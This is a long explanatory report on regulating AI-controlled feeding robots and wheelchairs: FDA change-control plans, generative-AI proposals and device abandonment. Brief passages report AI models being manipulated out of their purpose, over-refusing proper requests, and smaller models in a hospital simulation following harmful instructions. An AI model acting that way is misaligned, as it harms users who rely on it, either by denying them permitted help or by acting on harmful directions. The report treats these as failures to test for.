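The new edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft in mid-June 2026. It covers physical contact between people and robots, as feeding and dressing robots require, but ISO does not intend it for medical applications, so a feeding arm sold as a medical device would fall outside it. The 2024 draft also set no requirements for robots that carry people, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*.

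### Three hundred thousand bites

A maker who follows ISO 14971 still has to estimate how often the robot fails. The calculation used earlier for kerbs also gives the length of trial that a feeding robot needs. To claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails at less than a proportion *p* of bites, the maker needs *n* independent bites without a failure, where

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

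The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. To show a failure rate below one in 100,000, the maker needs about 300,000 bites without a failure. If 100 people each take 100 bites a day with the robot, the trial lasts 30 days. One failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 474,000 bites, or 47 days.

Even a perfect result leaves some risk. A person who takes 100 bites a day takes 36,500 a year, so a robot that fails slightly less often than once in 100,000 bites could still fail about once every three years.

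The bites are also not fully independent, because each person sits the same way and tends to eat similar food each time. If the robot fails only with people who have a certain kind of head tremor, the relevant sample size is the 100 people, not the 300,000 bites. By the same rule, a trial of 100 people with no failures shows only that fewer than about 3% of users have a condition that makes the robot fail.

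A run-time monitor could in principle reduce the amount of testing needed. If the controller makes a dangerous error in one bite per 1,000 and the monitor misses one error in 100, the robot fails once in 100,000 bites. Showing the controller's error rate takes about 3,000 bites, and showing the monitor's miss rate takes about 300 errors, all of which the monitor catches. Waiting for 300 errors to occur naturally would take 300,000 bites, so engineers would have to provoke them on a test rig.

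The multiplication is valid only if the monitor does not tend to fail on the same bites as the controller. GUARDIAN does not fully meet this condition because it relies partly on the decoder's confidence. In 42% of its failures, the decoder was confident in a wrong command. MammoBot's designers recommended a second, independent check on each planned movement, which would come closer to meeting the condition.

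A model update may restart the count, because the 300,000 bites are evidence about one controller, and a retrained model may fail on bites that the old one handled well. A maker that retrained every month would finish each 30-day trial just as the next model replaced the one it had tested. A new screen colour would not restart the count, because it does not alter how the arm moves. Tests of the spoon or the motors also remain valid if those parts and the forces on them stay the same.

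The count can lose its value even without an update. The decoders in the GUARDIAN tests were right 51% to 59% of the time during development but only 27% to 46% of the time in the final test, a drop that Kim and Parker Jones attribute partly to changes in people's brain signals. ISO's final draft also recognises models that continue to learn from each new patient's data. Such a controller would change during the 30 days of the trial, so the maker would have to show by testing that the fixed parts around it, such as speed limits and the monitor, prevent harm whatever the model has learned.

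## The FDA's 2026 proposals for devices that act on their own

A maker that retrains a robot's controller every month cannot run a 30-day trial and wait for a new 510(k) clearance each time. US law lets the FDA approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). During 2026 the agency floated ideas for medical devices that use generative AI, drafted advice on surgical robots, and held a workshop on robots with autonomous functions. The rules on PCCPs are in force, but the ideas and draft advice were still open to change in December 2026.

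### Changes that FDA approves in advance

FDA was accepting PCCPs as early as 2020, before any law provided for them, according to the law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress supplied the legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device law, in the same act that created the cybersecurity duties of section 524B. FDA finalised its current guidance on PCCPs for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The trade association AdvaMed has since asked FDA to update it to match other guidance, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals.

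FDA expects a plan to have three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It also states whether each change will reach every device or only some, and whether the software will make it automatically.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release the update and inform users.
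3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker may make a listed change without a new submission only if it follows the protocol, the new version passes the tests, and the device keeps its intended use. The ordinary rules apply to any other change. FDA advises makers to mention the plan in the labelling, so that users know the device may change.

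The table applies this advice to invented changes in an assistive robot.

| Change | Likely to fit a PCCP? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a wheelchair's kerb model on more images | Yes | The chair's purpose stays the same, and the maker can set pass marks in advance |
| Replace a camera with one of similar quality | Probably | The maker can test both cameras on the same kerbs |
| Let a feeding robot adapt its bite timing to each user | Probably, within fixed limits | Each robot will behave differently, so the maker has to test the limits |
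| Raise the wheelchair's top speed near kerbs | Unlikely | The same error would do more harm |
| Turn a braking aid into a chair that drives itself | No | The chair's purpose and the user's role both change |
| Put food inside the mouth instead of in front of it | No | The robot creates hazards that the original tests did not cover |

The pass marks need care because small losses can add up. Suppose a plan allows each new kerb model to miss up to 5% more kerbs than the one before, since a modest test can't reliably detect a smaller difference. After 12 monthly updates, the chair could miss 80% more kerbs than the version FDA reviewed (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80), even though every update passed. A maker can avoid this by comparing each version with the one FDA reviewed. Congress took a similar precaution for later products by allowing only the version from before any changes under the plan to serve as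 a predicate.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can only be filed as part of a submission to the FDA. Makers of feeding arms that are exempt from 510(k) don't file one, so they can retrain a controller without a PCCP unless the change ends the exemption.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions, and invited comments until 19 October. On the paper's web page, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

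The paper covers only generative AI, meaning models that produce new content resembling the data they learned from. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes FDA's definition, which includes text, images, video, audio and "other digital content". A language model that takes spoken requests for a feeding robot fits this definition, but a model that only sorts camera images into "kerb" and "no kerb" does not. Motor commands from a vision-language-action model are arguably digital content, but FDA's published examples are mostly about medical advice and prescriptions, so it is unclear whether FDA meant to include them.

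MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics disagrees in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), citing UpDoc, a product FDA cleared in December 2025, in which a language model holds the conversation and a fixed protocol works underneath. Similarly, in the feeding robot FEAST, a language model changes the list of steps and other software moves the arm. UpDoc may therefore be a useful precedent for robots, though a feeding robot adds the risk of injuring someone with the spoon.

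### Two axes of risk

FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two axes. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the activity axis has four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone, such as a risk score for heart disease;
- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care;
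- action under the supervision of a health care professional;
- fully autonomous action.

The other axis measures how much harm an incorrect output could do, from limited to severe. A device that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, although both devices act on their own. A device that only gives information can also rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on adjusting insulin near the top and advice on a cream for poison ivy near the bottom.

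FDA also treats the difference between informing and directing as a matter of degree. Advice can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily lower the rating.

The agency has not placed any assistive robot on these axes. The placings below are only illustrative and include functions that may not use generative AI.

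| Function | Activity | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding robot tells a blind user what is on the plate | Non-directive information | Limited, but severe if the user has a food allergy |
| Feeding robot changes its speed at the user's spoken request | Action without a professional | Limited for most users, severe for someone who has difficulty swallowing |
| Feeding robot decides when to hold food in front of the lips | Fully autonomous action | Moderate |
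| Feeding robot puts food inside the mouth | Fully autonomous action | Severe |
| Wheelchair warns of a kerb | Action-directing information | Severe if the user relies on the warning |
| Wheelchair brakes at kerbs while the user steers | Fully autonomous braking | Severe |
| Wheelchair drives itself to a destination | Fully autonomous action | Severe |

Rating functions separately suits robots, because one machine can have functions with different degrees of control. The activity axis suits them less well, because its supervised position assumes that a health care professional is supervising, and at home the supervisor is usually the user. A person who signals a feeding robot before each bite and can turn away from the spoon supervises it quite effectively. Someone who gives the same signal but cannot move their head has much less control once the spoon is moving, so for them the feeding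 function belongs nearer the autonomous end.

The time a person has to stop an error also matters. A patient who receives bad advice about insulin may have minutes or hours to question it. A wheelchair moving at five miles an hour covers the last metre before a kerb in 0.45 seconds, which is too little time for most people to recognise the error and react. A third axis, covering the time available and whether the person is physically able to intervene, would separate these cases better than the word "autonomous" does.

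In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971. In her reading, less oversight makes an incorrect output more likely to hurt someone. The comparison works only partly, because a very reliable autonomous function can be less likely to cause harm than an unreliable supervised one. Covington adds that FDA has not explained how positions on the grid correspond to the three device classes, or how much evidence each position would require. A maker could therefore place its wheelchair on the grid and still not know whether the device needed a clinical trial.

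### Patients as users

The FDA is considering whether functions used by patients should rank higher than the same functions used by professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the reason is that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Many wheelchair users have a different difficulty, because they can see that the chair is about to miss a kerb but cannot stop it.

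The agency also recognises that excessive caution can cause harm. A tool that sends everyone to an emergency department would perform badly, as would one that sends too few people. The same reasoning would apply to a wheelchair that brakes for every shadow or a feeding robot that treats ordinary requests as dangerous.

FDA also asks what a device should be compared with. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the options include the care a patient would probably receive without the device, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing. For assistive robots, this comparison could account for the harm of having no device, but it could also set too low a standard. Almost any powered wheelchair is better than staying in bed, so a chair that failed to detect many kerbs would pass. Comparing the chair with the same model under joystick control would be more demanding. For a person who cannot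 use a joystick, a fair comparison might be a chair pushed by an attendant.

### Examinations and supervised practice

The FDA would have makers test generative devices roughly as medical schools and hospitals test doctors. No one can test a device on every request, just as no one examines a doctor on every case they might meet. The maker would first run benchmarks, which are standard tests similar to a written exam, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. It would have to test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and screens. Good scores for the language model alone, such as those in Nakao and Takemoto's simulated hospital room, would not be enough.

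Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might benchmark, and a maker would choose the ones that suit its device. Three concern safety, four clinical skill, two performance across different conditions and people, and one the behaviour of agents. Several would be useful for robots:

- A device should stay within its purpose when someone tries to manipulate it, but refusing too many proper requests also counts as a failure. Some of the models in the hospital simulation would probably lose marks for this.
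- A device should work for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy. The maker of a voice-controlled feeding arm could extend this to speech affected by a stroke or cerebral palsy.
- A device should express doubt when it is unsure. False confidence on a contested question counts as a safety failure.

None of the ten elements covers how hard a machine presses, how it behaves when a person moves suddenly, or whether it can stop without hurting anyone. A feeding robot could therefore meet all ten and still be unsafe to use, so its maker would also need force limits and a hazard analysis.

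FDA describes five approaches for the clinical stage, in order of increasing rigour. The maker could run the device on past patient data, or use "shadow deployment", in which the device works alongside normal care without affecting it. It could also test the device with actors trained to play patients, have clinicians judge its performance on real cases, or run a prospective study. FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

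Past data and shadow deployment suit software that gives advice, but they provide weaker evidence for a feeding robot because its movements change what the person does next. In a shadow deployment, the model predicts when it would offer each bite while a carer feeds the person, and the maker compares its timing with the carer's. This comparison cannot show whether the person would flinch at a robot arm. Actors can imitate a flinch, but they may not reproduce the timing of a real tremor or a weak swallow. A robot that touches people will probably need a prospective study with its intended users, and FDA might reasonably require one at a lower position on the grid than for advisory software.

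FDA would also accept an AI model as a grader if it is independent of both the device's maker and the company that developed the model under test. GPT-5.4 would not have met that condition when it graded its own answers in Nakao and Takemoto's study.

### Models from other companies, and agents

A device maker may use another company's language model, which that company can change without the maker's consent. FEAST, for instance, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the supplier changed such a model, a robot might interpret "a bit slower" differently even though its maker had changed nothing. A PCCP covers changes that the maker plans, so it helps with a supplier's change only if the maker can keep the old model until the new one has passed the tests in the protocol. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and advance notice of changes.

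The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and which ones it should review. Arnold & Porter describes options ranging from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. For a robot that feeds people, a record alone would be a weak safeguard, because the user would be the first to experience any mistake.

The agency has also proposed a voluntary master file for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on. The model's developer would confidentially give FDA information about its training data and known failures, and promise to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show its own product was safe and effective. Innolitics reports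 that FDA doubts whether developers have enough reason to take part, quoting the agency's view that they have "limited incentive to disclose".

The FDA treats AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software, as a special case but has not proposed separate rules for them. It asks whether agents need extra evaluation, since people have fewer chances to review each step. The benchmark for agents would test whether the system plans within safe limits, detects when a tool has failed, and stops for human approval before an irreversible action.

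A robot that scoops food, carries it and waits for a signal arguably fits this description. Pausing for approval makes sense before the spoon enters the mouth, but pausing with the spoon in the mouth would be dangerous. For a wheelchair, the last safe point for approval is before the front wheels leave the kerb. The maker would have to find these points through a hazard analysis of the task, because the "irreversible" moments differ for each robot.

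### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper's most consequential idea is that FDA might accept greater uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Wilson Sonsini describes three kinds of monitoring that FDA has in mind. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The maker could also watch for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as the users or their surroundings change. FDA asks whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring and how to evaluate those agents.

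Innolitics argues strongly for the trade. It says a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of people and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring finds failures that no study could predict. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it helps companies get devices through FDA review, and its author proposed the same trade to an FDA committee in 2024. But the argument about rare failures is sound, because even a very large trial can miss them.

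Less testing before release puts the first users at greater risk. If a maker tests a feeding robot on 3,000 bites without a failure instead of 300,000, it can claim only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If 1,000 people then each take 100 bites a day, there could be up to 100 failures on the first day, compared with one after the longer trial. Monitoring would reveal the problem quickly, but only after many people had been hurt. If the first group were ten people, each with a helper, there could be about one failure a day, and the helper would be there to deal with it. Less testing is therefore much easier to defend if FDA also limits how fast the maker can add users.

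The proposed methods also suit chatbots better than robots. If a feeding robot makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 bites and clinicians review 1,000 random bites each month, they have about a 1% chance of seeing an error in a given month. Reviewing the moments when a user pulled away or pressed stop would work better. Doing this properly would probably require video from inside people's homes, and some users will strongly object to that.

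Repeated benchmarks are also limited because the user can change even if the model doesn't. Someone with motor neurone disease may lose control of their neck over a few months. If the robot then began to mispredict where their mouth would be, it would still pass its standard test. Drift monitoring could catch this if the robot compared each user's recent movements with its training data and flagged the user for reassessment when the two differed too much.

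Lenz writes that the monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers, and that FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to let data collected after sale make up for weak evidence before it. Under section 522 of the device law, FDA can already order a maker to study certain Class II and Class III devices after sale, including those whose failure would probably have serious health consequences. FDA could use this power for a wheelchair but not for a Class I feeding arm.

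In September 2025, FDA had already asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its questions included how to detect and respond to changes in performance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reported that industry groups wanted FDA to rely on its existing quality system rules instead of creating a new framework. Using existing rules would spare small makers more paperwork, but Lenz points out that under those rules a design change triggers new verification, and a model's performance can drift without a design change.

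The FDA also wants views on how to divide the work among makers, clinicians and health care institutions. A hospital can assign someone to review a device's errors, but a person living alone with a feeding robot has no institution to do this, so the maker would need to pay for it.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

FDA issued a draft guidance on premarket submissions for robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). The 50-page draft sets out what FDA would like makers to submit for surgical robots of all types (Fornell, *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots*, 2026). It is a more advanced step than the discussion paper because FDA normally revises a draft after comments and then issues a final version. AI and surgical robots are both among the agency's guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October (Taylor,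 *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

Industry and patient groups asked for changes. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* lists their main requests as limiting the cybersecurity requirements, aligning the draft with other FDA guidance, and addressing questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed's letter of 23 November called for guidance that was more "risk based" and "less prescriptive", in the words of a Targeted News Service headline. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also wanted a more risk-based approach, but on cybersecurity and training it asked FDA to clarify its expectations.

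There is a reasonable case for limiting the draft's cybersecurity provisions. FDA already has general cybersecurity guidance, and a second list for surgical robots could conflict with it or become outdated sooner. A robot that only holds a camera may also need less testing than one that cuts. But a remotely controlled surgical robot depends on its network link, and losing that link during an operation could injure the patient. Shorter guidance would also leave makers' duties under section 524B unchanged while giving them less advice on how to satisfy reviewers.

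The requests about simulation also matter outside surgery. A simulator can test a feeding robot on 300,000 bites without risk to anyone, so it could greatly reduce the cost of testing a learned controller. But if the simulator leaves out coughing, a robot could pass every test and still be unsafe when a person coughs. FDA raises a similar concern in the discussion paper, asking how makers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. One answer would be to use simulation to search for failures and physical tests to estimate how often they occur.

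The draft does not cover assistive robots, and much of the thinking behind surgical robots would transfer poorly to them. On its *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* page, the FDA advises hospitals to make sure that surgeons have proper training and credentials and that other staff complete training. Someone using a feeding arm may have only a manual and help from a relative who has watched a video. The arm's maker cannot count on a trained operator to control the remaining risk, so it has to build more of the protection into the machine.

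### The December workshop

The FDA announced its workshop on the same day as the draft guidance and held it on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes a scope wider than surgery, covering robotic medical devices "designed to interact with patients" that can act autonomously or under remote control. The agency invited patients and the general public as well as makers and clinicians, and hoped to learn about users' experience to weigh benefits and risks.

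Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and both terms appear on FDA's pages during the transition. In these documents SI is only a new name for AI and does not mean that a device is unusually capable.

FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. That total would not include robots exempt from authorisation. Feeding arms could therefore be missing from the experience FDA draws on, even though the workshop's description covers them.

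Remote control could be a useful fallback for assistive robots. If the confidence of a wheelchair's model dropped at a crossing, a remote operator could take over, which might help a user who cannot steer. But with a half-second delay in the connection, a chair moving at five miles an hour would travel more than a metre before it responded, so it would have to slow down before the operator took over. The link would also give outsiders another way to take control, and the operator would see whatever the camera captured. Kelly connects FDA's interest in remote operation with the spread of remote surgery, but surgical patients have staff beside them who can step in, and a wheelchair user on a street does not.

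| Document or event | Status in December 2026 | Feeding arm at home | Wheelchair with autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCCP guidance | Final, not binding, but based on a law | Only if the arm needs a premarket submission | Covered |
| Generative AI paper | For discussion only | Covered if the arm uses a generative model for a medical purpose | Covered only if it uses a generative model |
| Surgical robot guidance | Draft | Not covered | Not covered |
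| Workshop | Held, with no rules attached | Within the subject if the arm is a medical device | Within the subject |

A care robot with no medical purpose would fall outside all four. FDA's rules could then cover a learned controller when it guides a hospital patient but not when the same controller guides a nursing-home resident.

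## Implants and robots whose makers stopped supporting them

FDA's ideas for closer monitoring after sale assume that the maker will stay in business, and stay willing to do the work, for as long as people use the device. That assumption failed for users of the Argus II, a retinal implant; the ReWalk, a walking exoskeleton; and Moxie, a companion robot for children. These cases are relevant to AI-controlled assistive robots because each product depended on spare parts, servers or staff that its owner did not control. However, the implant and the exoskeleton have no learned controller, and Moxie used AI to hold conversations but did not lift, steer or feed anyone.

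### The Argus II retinal implant

The Argus II gave limited sight to people with retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the retina. A camera on glasses sent video to a separate processor, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels. A transmitter on the glasses sent the pattern to electrodes on the retina, and the user saw patches of light and dark. Terry Byland, a user, said in Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that it helped him stay between the white lines of a pedestrian crossing.

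The implant gained its European CE mark in March 2011. FDA approved it in February 2013 under a rare-condition exemption that requires "probable benefit" instead of full proof of effectiveness, as Akodad, Haon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Orphan medical devices*. More than 350 people received one. In July 2019 the maker, Second Sight, wrote to users that it would stop making the implant but that the level of support would not change. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold its laboratory equipment without telling users. Ross Doerr heard the news when he rang his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job.

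Users lost repairs, promised upgrades and access to people who understood the device. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke in November 2020, he had "no vision, no Argus, and no support", as quoted by Patient Safety Learning. He appealed for another processor and found one, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. Doerr's implant worked, but his dentist was afraid to X-ray him. When his doctor wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, Doerr could not find out whether the scan was safe.

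Barbara Campbell's implant shut down in a New York subway station in 2013, when Second Sight was still selling the product, so the company's collapse did not cause every failure. *An update on visual prosthesis* puts the implant's working life at around five years, although Byland's was still working after about seven.

Second Sight told users about its remaining spare glasses and processors only after *IEEE Spectrum* reporters began asking questions. It later merged with a drug-implant company to form Vivani Medical. Akodad and colleagues date the merger to August 2023, but *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026) gives 2022. Some support then resumed, using leftover stock and the Argus 2s, a newer set of external parts that FDA had approved in February 2021, but nobody can repair the implant inside the eye.

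FDA's record now names Cortigent, a Vivani subsidiary, as the company responsible for Argus. In July 2026 Vivani agreed to merge Cortigent into ClearOne, a conferencing equipment maker that had already sold its business. Koff reports that Cortigent's auditors doubted whether it could stay in business, so Argus users may lose support a second time.

### The ReWalk exoskeleton

Michael Straight, a former jockey, has been paralysed from the chest down since a racing fall in 2009. He took a ReWalk exoskeleton home in November 2015 and used it two or three times a week, walking about 1,000 steps each time. In June 2024 the watch that controls it stopped working. The Sun Journal attributed the failure to a tiny component between the watch and its battery.

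Staff at the maker, Lifeward (formerly ReWalk Robotics), told him they no longer serviced machines more than five years old. When he asked where to buy the part, his contact suggested searching the internet. He found the battery but not the connecting piece. He left several messages, and nobody rang back. After three months he went to a local television station. Lifeward then responded quickly, and its chief executive, Larry Jasinski, apologised and sent a new watch overnight.

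Jasinski said the limit was five years because FDA had approved the exoskeleton for that length of use. Such a limit addresses a real safety concern, since joints and frames wear out, and a frame that breaks could drop a person who cannot feel or move their legs. But Lifeward had also applied the limit to the watch, which does not weaken the frame, as Jasinski recognised when he sent one.

The new watch solved Straight's immediate problem, but the company did not announce any change to the limit for other users. Jasinski also encouraged him to buy a newer model, which costs about $100,000. Medicare had begun paying 80% of the price, leaving patients to pay about $20,000, but it did not cover people with injuries as high on the spine as Straight's. Jasinski expected to win an exception for him.

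A safety measure can also fail when a maker no longer has a service department. In a recall of 350 ReWalk units over charging problems, the company told users to stop using the system and call their service representative if the charger's lights flashed, according to the FDA. Without a service department, users could still stop using the system but would have nobody to call.

### Moxie

Moxie was a foot-tall robot that played games, told jokes and talked with children aged 5 to 10 about their feelings. It cost $799 and needed a constant connection to AI software on its maker's servers, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). In December 2024 the maker, Embodied, announced that an investor had withdrawn and that the company was closing. Moxie would probably stop working within days.

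Embodied's *Closing FAQs* ruled out refunds and ended all warranties, though buyers from the previous 30 days might get something back if another company bought Embodied's assets. Embodied said its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. It also told parents that the cloud functions "cannot be replicated locally".

Embodied's own team replicated some functions of the Moxie robot's servers in OpenMoxie, software that a family can run at home. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to install one last update before the company's servers shut down, on 30 January 2025 at the latest. Embodied offered no technical support and referred owners to a Reddit forum. It said it did not guarantee that the software was secure and that whoever installed it bore the risk.

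The software kept Moxie usable for families who heard about it in time and were able to set it up. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* suggests that many owners missed the update or could not finish the installation. The article also describes how the collapse of Aldebaran, which made the companion robot Pepper, left customers unsure whether anyone would support their robots.

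### Four kinds of dependence

These users depended on their devices in different ways, and a remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for another.

| Dependence | Argus II | ReWalk | Moxie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Some sight for getting about | Standing and walking | None |
| Skill | Learning to interpret patches of light | More than a year of training | Practice at conversation and taking turns |
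| Emotional | Hope of better sight from upgrades | Feeling "paralyzed all over again" | Loss of a friend |
| Technical | Glasses, processor, specialist staff | Watch, service department | Servers, app, final update |

A user is bodily dependent on a device if they cannot move, eat or carry out another basic function without it. In a study published in 2012, Worobey and colleagues surveyed 723 wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries and found that more than half had needed a repair within a six-month period. Breakdowns had left some people stranded or made them miss medical appointments. Straight was only partly dependent on his device, since he used it to walk for a few sessions a week, but he reported that walking helped to regulate his bowel and bladder and stopped his leg spasms.

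Medical researchers have described the same problem with deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes to send pulses into the brain and treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* uses the term "deprivation harms" for the harm to patients when a trial ends and nobody will maintain their implants. A patient's severe condition may return, or they may lose a function that the implant had restored. Insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental.

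There is less evidence on the loss of skill. Straight repeatedly failed the balance and strength tests he had to pass before taking the ReWalk home. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, a developer recalls the shock of a tetraplegic person who had trained long and hard to use a brain-controlled exoskeleton and then had to give it up when the trial ended. These accounts show how much work a user can lose, but not how fast the ability fades. Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill decay in 1998 and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and that physical skills lasted better than mental ones. None of those studies involved assistive robots.

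People can also lose older skills while the new device is working. A person who could eat slowly with an adapted spoon may lose that skill after two years with a feeding robot, and the carer who used to help may get out of practice. If the robot's maker then closes, the household has to relearn the old method. Regular meals without the robot would keep them both in practice, but would take away some of the independence that the robot was bought for.

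Emotional dependence has drawn the most research. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, describe videos of children sobbing and pleading for someone to save the robot Moxie. The researchers narrowed 280 social media search results to 11 and chose four videos that contained distress, so the clips show that some children grieved but not how many. Attachment to robots does seem common. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study in which 18 of 19 families kept a reading robot after the children had outgrown it.

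Adults are affected too. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that people download AI companions to relieve loneliness, including when it comes from living alone or from a physical injury. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) compares the reaction to a shutdown with bereavement, and adds that grieving users get little sympathy and learn to hide their grief. In workshops on wellbeing robots with 22 people, described in *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), participants worried more about emotional harm than physical harm. Yet ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, does not appear to cover emotional safety.

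The makers' troubles led to losses for users because the devices depended on separate equipment. Straight's exoskeleton, Perk's implant and the Moxie robots were all intact, but the exoskeleton's watch, the implant's processor and the robots' server failed. A replacement watch or processor was cheap compared with the device it controlled.

### Right-to-repair laws

Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply parts, tools and instructions to owners and independent repairers. Colorado passed the first one for powered wheelchairs in 2022, and it also covers the chair's software. Washington State passed a wheelchair law in 2025. Yang and colleagues found no such law anywhere for companion robots. Colorado's law would not have helped an exoskeleton user like Straight because it covers only powered wheelchairs, although these laws address requests like his for one small part.

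Manufacturers object to independent repair on safety grounds. A repairer who enters the wrong settings could let a wheelchair drive too fast with its seat raised, and the manufacturer might then be sued. Tools that give repairers access to the control software could also give attackers access. In a 2018 report to Congress on medical device servicing, the FDA concluded that the evidence did not show a widespread public health problem that would justify new rules, and that many independent servicers did good work. The report covered devices in general, so it is weaker evidence about wheelchairs with learned controllers, which hardly anyone had repaired by then.

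Such chairs make some repairs harder. Suppose a kerb-detecting camera sits one metre above the ground, and a repairer unknowingly mounts the replacement tilted down by two degrees. The software would judge a kerb two metres away to be about 19 centimetres farther away than it is, and the chair would brake late. This is a reason for the maker to publish a calibration test, in which the chair has to find a marker at a known distance before it will drive by itself, but not to withhold replacement cameras. Chargers, tyres and joystick cables need no such test.

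Repair laws would have given Straight a claim against Lifeward, which was in business, but they cannot make a dissolved company produce parts. Even with these laws, a user may have to wait for an insurer to authorise the work.

### Published software, escrow and working without a server

In software escrow, the maker deposits its software with an independent agent, who releases it if the maker closes. OpenMoxie instead exists because a company chose to publish software in its last weeks, and families were lucky that the company still had engineers to do the work.

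For a robot that moves people, the deposit would have to include the program code, the model's weights, the tests that each version must pass, and the private key that signs updates. A wheelchair that accepts only firmware signed by the maker will reject a volunteer's repair as well as an attacker's file. If the agent published the key, anyone could sign an update. It would be safer to pass the key to a named successor, or to send out a last update that lets an owner register a new key while physically at the chair. The second method would also let any carer or relative who can reach the controls register a key.

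Makers have reasonable objections to depositing or publishing their software. Keeping a deposit up to date costs money. Software may be a failing company's most valuable asset, and giving it away leaves less for creditors. A maker also cannot deposit another company's language model. Published software without a maintainer becomes less secure every time somebody finds a flaw, which matters far more in a wheelchair than in a toy.

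Designing the robot to work without a server avoids part of this problem. Yang and colleagues propose three layers: full functions online, fewer functions on the home network, and basic ones with no connection. On a feeding arm, the lowest layer could be a scripted motion that the user starts with a switch. The arm should not simply fall back on a small onboard language model, since the smaller models in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital simulation followed more harmful instructions. The extra computer would raise the price, and each layer needs its own testing. Still, an arm that can only repeat one motion is better than one that stops, because some users are harmed when the arm stops.

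Yang and colleagues showed their four clips to 72 US adults and asked whether a companion robot's service should have to continue after its company closed. Support and opposition were nearly equal. Opponents asked who would pay a bankrupt company's bills, and some thought that attachment to the robot was unhealthy or that losing it was a useful lesson. One parent suggested a managed phase-out, which would give a child time to say goodbye. The clips showed only distressed children, and respondents were not selected for owning the robot, so the survey is useful for identifying arguments but not for learning what affected families want.

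### Support periods and who funds them

A maker could state at the time of sale how long it will supply parts, updates and advice. Doerr said of the promise he received that "lifetime support means the life of the company". A fixed period is clearer and would help define "abandonment". *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* reports a definition of abandonment for neurological devices that a group of patients, clinicians and other stakeholders agreed on. The definition includes failing to obtain proper consent, failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, and failing to meet immediate needs that affect safety or make the device ineffective.

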